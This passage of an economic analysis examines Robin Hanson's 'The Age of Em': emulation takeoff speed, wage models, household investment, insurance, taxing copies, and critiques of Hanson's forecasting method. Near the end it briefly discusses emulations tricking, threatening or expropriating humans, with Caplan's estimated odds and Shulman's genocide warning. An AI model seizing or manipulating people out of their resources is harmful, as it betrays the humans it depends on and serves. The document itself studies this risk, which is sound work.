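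Delaying emulations by law would make their arrival more sudden, as Hanson argued in 1994. If computer prices halve every two years, a copy that would cost $60 an hour at the start of a ten-year ban would cost less than $2 at the end. The ban would give people ten more years to prepare, but it would remove the period when emulations would threaten only the best-paid jobs.

### Hanson and Shulman on a sudden takeoff

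In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argued that the change could be sudden even if the first useful copies were expensive, because the company that made them could set them to work on making emulations cheaper. In Shulman's model, the stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has, and the efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate of h × e.

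Suppose the project has used 20,000 researcher-years. With enough computers for 1,000 copies, it needs 20 years to double its knowledge. With enough for a million, it needs about a week. If each doubling of knowledge also doubles efficiency, the same computers can then run two million copies. The next doubling takes twice as much research but still only a week, so the number of copies keeps doubling weekly. If each doubling of knowledge raises efficiency by only 20%, each doubling takes about two-thirds longer than the one before.

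Shulman expected a government that discovered such a project to take it over and give it a large share of the country's computers. A company that avoided a takeover could pay for hardware by selling its copies' work.

Hanson replied that profits from selling emulations don't make a company better at improving them, and that others could invest in research too. He added that the company's own copies wouldn't be cheap researchers, since it could have sold their hours to clients. Yudkowsky objected that the company would get its researchers at wholesale prices while rivals paid retail. Hanson answered that if this were such a big advantage, firms would merge into huge conglomerates to trade with themselves, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

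Shulman seems right about the period before anyone else can make or rent a cost-effective emulation, because rivals then have to hire humans and get less research for their money. Shulman and Hanson disagreed about how much the leading company could do before that period ended. Hanson thought the leader could hardly be more than a year ahead, because information leaks and there are few ways to build an emulation. But a one-year lead allows 52 doublings if efficiency doubles every week and only one if it doubles every year.

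Shulman's argument is strongest if computers are already cheap when the cell models arrive, because the first useful copies would then be cheap to run. Running a million copies continuously would cost more than $500 billion a year at $60 an hour, which few governments could afford, but about $88 million at one cent an hour. Hanson's own forecast of easy savings also supports Shulman's argument, because a thousandfold saving would cut the price of a $60 copy to six cents an hour. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save that much without understanding brains well enough to improve them, and with that understanding the workers would soon stop being recognizably human.

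In Shulman's version, most people might keep their jobs while the copies worked on research, then all lose them at about the same time. Hanson's version gives workers only a little more warning. A summary of a talk by Hanson (2023), in *What if Cheap Emulations?*, puts the whole transition at less than a decade. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson suggests that if the change were as gradual, relative to the pace of growth, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would start doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

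### A model with many kinds of jobs

The same article compares jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. Machines do the jobs below the waterline, and humans do the ones above it, such as gourmet cooking. As machines improve, the water rises and covers more jobs, but this also raises the value of the jobs still above it. In the 1920s, mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands while raising the pay of the people who designed cars.

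In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson turned this picture into a model. He ranked all types of jobs by how large an advantage humans have over machines. Machines do the share b of jobs where that advantage is smallest, and humans do the rest. All the jobs complement one another, and each receives an equal share of total spending on labor.

Human workers as a group therefore earn a fixed fraction of output multiplied by the share of jobs they still do. The wage is:

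wage = constant × output per person × (1 − b)

In the job at the waterline, humans and machines must be equally good value. If a human there does three times as much as a machine, the human can earn three times what the machine costs:

wage = human advantage at the waterline × cost of a machine

Setting these equal gives:

human advantage / (1 − b) = constant × output per person / cost of a machine

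In Hanson's example, humans' advantage is three times as large in the 75th percentile job as in the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22% a year.

1. When machines go from doing 25% of jobs to 75%, human advantage at the waterline triples.
2. The share of jobs that humans do falls from 75% to 25%. Dividing by a number one-third as large triples the left side again, so it rises ninefold in total.
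3. On the right side, output per person rises by a factor of 1.22 each year. The cost of a machine falls by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2. The right side therefore rises by a factor of 1.22 × 1.41 = 1.73 a year.
4. After four years it has risen by 1.73⁴, which is about 9, so the change takes four years.

The number of machine workers per human rises 27-fold in that time. The human wage falls by about a quarter, because a human at the waterline now earns three times the cost of a machine, and that cost has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

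The result depends heavily on how much the human advantage varies between jobs. The table changes only how much larger that advantage is in the 75th percentile job than in the 25th, and keeps Hanson's other numbers.

| Difference in human advantage | Years for machines to go from 25% to 75% of jobs | Wage afterwards, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 50% |
| Threefold | 4 | 75% |
| Ninefold | 6 | 111% |

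Emulations belong near the top of the table, at least for desk jobs, because each does the work about as well as the human it replaces. Hanson compares human jobs to land and machines to water rising over it. In his picture the land is a wide plateau, so a small further rise in the water floods nearly all of it.

Ordinary AI is much less even across tasks, because it learns mostly from records and from tasks that computers can check. AI systems in 2026 do far more programming than cleaning, as Hanson's remark about janitors would suggest. But we can infer little from this about how suddenly emulations would take over, since an emulation would start with everything its original knew about the job. If AI does most desk work first, people will have gone through much of the transition before emulations arrive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that there is a good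 case for investing in emulation before general AI arrives mainly if a worldwide halt to AI development gives emulation time to mature, and that such a halt is unlikely.

The 22% growth rate is an assumption too. At 2%, machines would need six years instead of four, but workers would end up poorer, with wages falling by more than 60%. The model also assumes that people can change jobs instantly and all earn the same wage, so it leaves out the losses of someone who spent ten years learning a job that has disappeared.

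### Why wages can rise for decades before they fall

While humans do nearly all the jobs, losing a few hardly affects their pay. Suppose output per person grows 2% a year and machines take over one percentage point of jobs each year. In the first year, the human share falls from 100% to 99%, which lowers wages by 1%, but growth more than makes up for it. Wages keep rising for 50 years, and by then they are about 35% higher.

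Once humans do only half the jobs, losing one more percentage point of all jobs cuts their pay by 2%, which cancels the year's growth. After that, wages fall, and by the time humans do a tenth of the jobs, they earn about 40% less than at the start. Decades of rising wages during automation are therefore no evidence that wages will keep rising.

How far wages eventually fall depends on the last few jobs, much as in Korinek and Suh's model. Once human advantage reaches an upper limit, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, unless enough customers insist on being served by humans.

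### Two households

Falling wages need not make people poor, because people can also live on what they own. In a post on Econlib (2011), Caplan reported that he and Hanson nearly agreed about this. Both expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, while humans lived well on income from land, capital and robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economists Julian Simon, who thought population growth made people richer, and Thomas Malthus, who thought it kept them poor.

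Consider two households that each start out spending $60,000 a year. One lives entirely on wages, while the other has $1.2 million in shares and spends 5% of their value each year. Suppose wages follow Hanson's example for four years and then halve every two years, along with computer prices. Output per person keeps growing at 22%. The shares return 27% a year, since Hanson expects returns to rise with growth, and the household reinvests whatever it doesn't spend.

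| Year | Household living on wages | Household living on shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 | $45,000 | $133,000 |
| 8 | $11,000 | $294,000 |
| 12 | $2,800 | $652,000 |

The second household keeps up with the economy only because it reinvests most of its return. If it spent the entire 27% return, it would have $324,000 a year from the start, but its income would never grow.

A household with wages would need only $105,000 in shares to be able to spend $60,000 again in year 12, nearly all of it from the shares. It would go through a difficult period first, with only about $37,000 to spend in year 8, because its wages would fall faster than its small investment grew.

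Housing costs could change this result. One reader of Caplan's post argued that land rents would rise so high that people without land would struggle to pay for housing. If rent rose as fast as output per person, a home that now costs $15,000 a year would cost $163,000 in year 12. The household living on shares would still spend a quarter of its budget on rent, but the one that started with $105,000 could not afford it. Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few cities, in which case rents might rise much less in the countryside.

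Another reader pointed out that most people own little land or capital. Caplan's forecast is for humans on average, so it can't be used to predict how someone who owns only their labor would fare.

### Spreading ownership

In 1994, Hanson advised people to hold a mix of assets, including mutual funds and real estate, or, if they couldn't, to save more. If most people owned a similar share of every kind of capital, including the firms that lend to emulations, most would get richer even as their wages fell. He warned that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into their homes, and that many who could diversify won't, and will then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

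People with no savings can't buy shares, so Hanson suggested letting them sell part of their future wages. Suppose a worker who earns $60,000 a year sells a fifth of the next 30 years' pay. A buyer who expects steady wages and wants a 10% return would pay about $113,000, enough for the shares in the example above. But a buyer who foresaw the wages in the table, and could earn 27% elsewhere, would pay only about $33,000. Workers therefore have to sell before investors expect the transition, when the workers themselves are least likely to see a reason to sell. Selling part of their future wages also gives workers less incentive to earn them.

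A government could instead buy shares and distribute them to everyone. It would have to raise the money and stop poor households from selling the shares too early. It would also have to choose the right shares, since the gains might go to foreign companies or to private ones that don't sell shares to the public.

### Insuring against lost wages

Insurance would let people pay a small amount now in exchange for an income if machines take their jobs. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down at once, but emulations could put nearly everyone out of work within a few years. If 100 million policyholders were each due $40,000 a year, the insurer would owe $4 trillion annually.

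The insurer could cover this only with assets that gain value in the same circumstances. If it put $22,000 per policy into shares that returned 27% a year and reinvested the returns for eight years, it could then pay $40,000 a year indefinitely. In effect, it would be holding shares on behalf of its customers. If the transition looked unlikely, the insurer could charge less by finding wealthy investors who would agree to pay only if emulations made them much richer. Someone would then have to enforce those agreements.

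The contract also needs a clear trigger. If it paid anyone who lost a job, some people would quit to collect. A policy tied to average wages would avoid this, but would pay nothing to the lawyers and programmers who lost their jobs while average wages were still rising.

### Taxing copies

A tax on copies would not require people to prepare in advance. How much it raised would depend mostly on the number of copies. If each copy cost 60 cents an hour to run, a 10% tax on that cost would be six cents per hour worked. A billion copies that each worked 4,380 hours a year would then raise about $260 billion a year, or about $33 for each of 8 billion people. With 100 billion copies, it would be about $3,300 each.

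As with a minimum wage, employers could avoid the tax by using copies that were hidden or abroad. A tax on land would be harder to avoid, but countries with no emulation cities would collect little from it.

Hanson's other objection is about fairness. He noted in 1994 that if each copy counts as a person, a tax on copies would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. In his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, he adds that redistribution between clans could have the same effect, because a clan with a large total income can have very poor members. He also expected politicians to have trouble identifying who had lost out, as they often do when trade or technology destroys jobs.

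All these remedies leave humans dependent on emulations to keep paying dividends, debts or taxes. In the 2008 debate, Shulman warned that biological humans would be an unusually prosperous minority, and that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved robbing and murdering such a minority. Hanson had been more optimistic in 1994, arguing that groups rarely revolt against people they live and work with. He gave the example that short people don't kill tall people, because some of their best friends are tall and they can't be sure which group would be next. He therefore wanted emulations to share banks and laws with humans, and warned against treating emulations as property or taxing them especially heavily.

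## Judging the method behind the detailed predictions

*The Age of Em* makes hundreds of specific forecasts and has two pages on how emulations might swear. People alive today may never be able to check most of these forecasts, so how much to trust them depends on Hanson's method.

### How Hanson builds the scenario

For each topic, Hanson works out what standard theory or evidence implies for a world with cheap emulations. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes a typical example. Mental fatigue lowers people's performance by about 0.1% per minute of work, and rest restores about 1% per minute. An hour's work lowers performance by about 6%, which takes about six minutes of rest to recover. From this and evidence that people need a break every hour or two, Hanson concludes that many tasks, and the copies made to do them, will last about an hour.

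When theory leaves several possibilities open, Hanson picks the most likely one if it stands out and otherwise the simplest. For example, according to passages that Caplan quotes on Econlib, the book's growth arguments are consistent with the economy doubling every month, week or day, and Hanson assumes a month from then on.

Each choice also has to fit the others, so assuming that the economy doubles every month affects how close together emulations have to be. Hanson explained on Overcoming Bias that a career of a subjective century should fit into one doubling time, so that workers' training stays useful until they retire. With monthly doubling, that requires roughly 1,000 times human speed, and emulations that fast have to be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably. If the economy doubled once a year, 100 times human speed would be enough, and they could be 150 km apart.

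The method produces a single baseline scenario that others can vary. In aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg quotes Hanson's estimate that this exact scenario has much less than a one in a thousand chance. Hanson still expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures in which his main assumptions hold. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest changes to the assumptions that would transform the outcome.

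### How uncertainty builds up

A reader quoted in Overcoming Bias' *4 Age of Em Web Reviews* called Hanson a victim of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one. Each added detail can make a story more convincing, but it also makes the whole story less likely to be true.

One page of the book contains a chain of five claims about cities. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it are. The chance that the chain is right so far falls at every step:

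1. Most meetings within a city are virtual: 80%.
2. Traffic congestion therefore falls a great deal: 64%.
3. Cities can therefore grow much larger: 51%.
4. Most emulations end up in a handful of them: 41%.
5. Cities and nations merge, leaving only a few nations that matter: 33%.

If each of the five steps had a 90% chance, the whole chain would have a 59% chance. The last claim could also come true for some other reason, so it is more likely than the whole chain.

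Separate claims don't weaken each other in this way. If a book made 200 unrelated forecasts, each with a 95% chance of being right, about 190 should come true, although the chance of all 200 coming true is only about 1 in 28,500. A scenario can therefore be almost certain to contain mistakes and still be a good guide. But many of Hanson's forecasts share assumptions, so a single mistake could make dozens of them wrong.

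Hanson supports detailed forecasting with examples of past successes, but Alexander found them unconvincing. Most of these forecasts covered only 10 to 30 years and predicted simple numbers, such as population. The only one similar in scope to Hanson's was a list of 28 predictions about life a century later, which the engineer John Watkins published in 1900. Alexander judged only eight of the 28 even somewhat correct.

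Another reviewer, Neerav Kingsland, asked whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted the industrial world. Hanson answered that today's sciences apply outside our own era, since they explain farming and foraging societies in some detail. That is good evidence that economics isn't limited to rich industrial countries. But scholars who explain past societies already know how those societies turned out, so their task is much easier than Hanson's.

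### Caplan's five random pages

In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked Caplan to accept the book's premises and judge how well its forecasts matched simple, widely accepted academic theory. He also asked where Caplan would rank him among social science professors given the same task. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that Hanson would be in at least the 99th percentile for the number of forecasts, but only the 20th for accuracy. If people copied docile workers and enslaved them, as Caplan expected, at least 90% of the details would be wrong.

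Hanson couldn't see why docility would affect most of the book, such as the forecasts about signal delays or about training one worker and copying it. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan chose them with a random number generator from the parts on economics, organization and sociology, three of the book's six. On Econlib, he discussed 23 quotations and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

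Hanson left four of the quotations out of his own count. Caplan had said he couldn't judge one, another led only to a dispute about the word "participate", and Hanson thought Caplan had misread the other two. Caplan disputed 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%.

Six of those 12 disputes came from the premise that workers would be docile. For example, Caplan saw no reason for docile copies to form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. Caplan also accepted three quotations as "Very vague, but ok". The score depends heavily on how one treats these nine judgments.

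| Scoring rule | Quotations disputed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's count | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Leave out the three vague quotations | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Leave out the six disputes about docility | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Count those six as agreements | 6 of 19 | 32% |

Hanson used the last rule to argue that he was mostly right apart from the docility dispute. But Caplan accepted one quotation, about emulations leaving human property alone, only because he expected them to be docile. Without that premise, he would presumably dispute the quotation, which would make the score 7 of 19, or 37%.

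Nineteen quotations are also a small sample. Even if they were random and unrelated, the share of claims that Caplan would dispute across those parts of the book could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. But Caplan chose which of roughly 35 claims to discuss, and claims on the same page are often related.

The audit measured how much Caplan agreed with the forecasts, not how likely they were to come true. It also didn't follow the standard Hanson had asked for, because Caplan gave his own opinions and, as Hanson complained, cited no research. It does show that much of the disagreement comes from one premise, whether the workers are free or docile slaves. This matters most for forecasts about identity, friendship and clans. It should matter much less for forecasts about hardware and cooling, but Caplan didn't sample the chapters on physics. A better test would have several economists score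 a complete list of claims twice, once under each assumption.

### What a different author might predict

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote the book's first academic review, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum 2017). He welcomed the use of social science but found some of the extrapolation strained. For example, Hanson had cited a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centers to support the claim that firms would still benefit from clustering in cities. Baum pointed out that emulation cities need not be large for the same reasons as data centers.

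Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Baum on Age of Em* that urban economists understand in some detail what makes businesses cluster or spread out. He argued from the fall in congestion, which is a much better argument than the Amazon article.

Baum also thought Hanson's personal tastes showed in the pages on combinatorial auctions and prediction markets. Hanson has for decades promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He answered that futurists usually imagine better machines but no better institutions, and that a more competitive world should adopt both. His answer gives a reason to expect new institutions, but not necessarily the ones he likes. Alexander compared this reasoning to Watkins's prediction that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient.

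Choosing a simple, competitive baseline also affects what the book leaves out. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, noted that the book's longest discussion of war is only two and a half pages long. Emulations who care about status, clan loyalty and intellectual property would have plenty to fight about, and wars could lead to powerful governments that regulate the markets Hanson assumes are free.

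Baum concluded that different authors would often make different forecasts. Hanson's imaginary panel of professors suggests a way to measure how often, which is to have ten professors work separately from the same assumptions. The forecasts they agreed on would probably come from shared theory, while the rest would depend more on the forecaster.

### Whether the workers would stay human

Hanson applies studies of humans to emulations, which assumes that emulations stay recognizably human, with only a limited set of tweaks to their minds. Alexander argued that competition would push the tweaks much further, because emulation would remove most of the obstacles to experimenting on brains. Researchers could try a change on thousands of copies and restore any that it harmed.

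They might learn to give a worker the focus that stimulants produce, without side effects elsewhere in the brain. An employer who controlled the worker's reward center could make the worker want only to do the task. Alexander expected such workers to be "effectively inhuman", with no interest in love or vacations. Forecasts based on human social life would then be useless, even if nobody had selected docile people to copy.

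In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that human habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, and that many still help people work. Breaks seem to raise productivity no matter how motivated the worker is, and a wandering mind can notice hidden problems. Workers who think only about their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships.

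This is persuasive for managers and salespeople, but less so for a task copy that checks contracts alone for an hour. Changing how brains work could also bring large gains. By Hanson's figures, a worker who didn't need six minutes of rest after each hour could do 10% more work on the same hardware. A clan with that advantage would take over any trade where a 3% lead can win all the business. One of Hanson's readers similarly argued that designers who cut an emulation's processing needs by 10% could capture an industry and keep a share of its wages. Hanson's reply therefore depends on his assumption that brains stay too opaque to redesign, which would make such improvements hard to find.

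### Resources beyond the Earth

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* that copied workers could change much more than the job market. They could take Mercury apart and build a Dyson sphere from the material, a swarm of collectors that captures the sun's energy. Each new collector could help power the construction of more. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as the world now uses, enough for energy use to double 44 times.

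Readers objected that simpler robots might be able to do the work, and that supply and demand would still apply to an economy with a Dyson sphere. Armstrong agreed that basic economics wouldn't change, but argued that Hanson also assumes society stays fairly stable during the transition, and that such a huge increase in resources might immediately make this false. He accepted that unforeseen difficulties would probably slow things down.

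Hanson's growth rate makes the problem more urgent. Suppose energy use rises in step with output and can grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold on Earth, the range Davidson and Hadshar suggested. An economy that doubled every month would reach the limit in 10 to 13 months. After that, it would have to use energy more efficiently, grow more slowly or expand into space.

Space would be a poor investment at first, because a project that took a year to pay off would have to return about 4,000 times its cost just to match monthly doubling on Earth. Space would become much more attractive once growth on Earth slowed, so Armstrong's objection is fairly weak for the first months of the era but strong after that.

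### Whether a year or two is long enough

Many of Hanson's forecasts describe an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing what they do. Wages close to the running cost are one example. But in a talk about the book, Hanson suggested that monthly doubling would continue for only a year or two. Caplan doubted that nations could merge that quickly, and the same doubt applies to anything else that takes years to settle.

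Hanson responded on Overcoming Bias by counting economic doublings instead of years. He estimated that other AI was about three centuries away, in which time today's economy would double 20 times. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. These would take only ten months, but each would be long enough for a subjective career of a century, so the remaining period would last at least ten subjective centuries. Other AI has since advanced much faster than he assumed, so that period could be far shorter.

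Even if the era did last a year, different parts of the economy would settle at different speeds. At 1,000 times human speed, ten years of training takes less than four days, so clans could enter new trades and develop new customs many times over, while a power station might still take a year to build.

Wages depend on both kinds of process. In the example where pay fell from $30 an hour to $1.18, labor had to grow about 3,300-fold while everything else stayed the same. That is almost 12 doublings, which would take nearly a year if the number of workers doubled monthly. A one-year era would therefore end about when wages reached the level Hanson predicts for it, unless much of the fall happened during the transition.

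Counting subjective time also makes the forecast for humans less reassuring, because a year long enough for emulations to settle into stable institutions is also long enough for those institutions to break down. Baum expected emulations to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. Hanson replied that less intelligent people have usually kept their property, and that retirees still control great wealth. But Caplan calculated on Econlib that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. Hanson answered on Econlib that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth.
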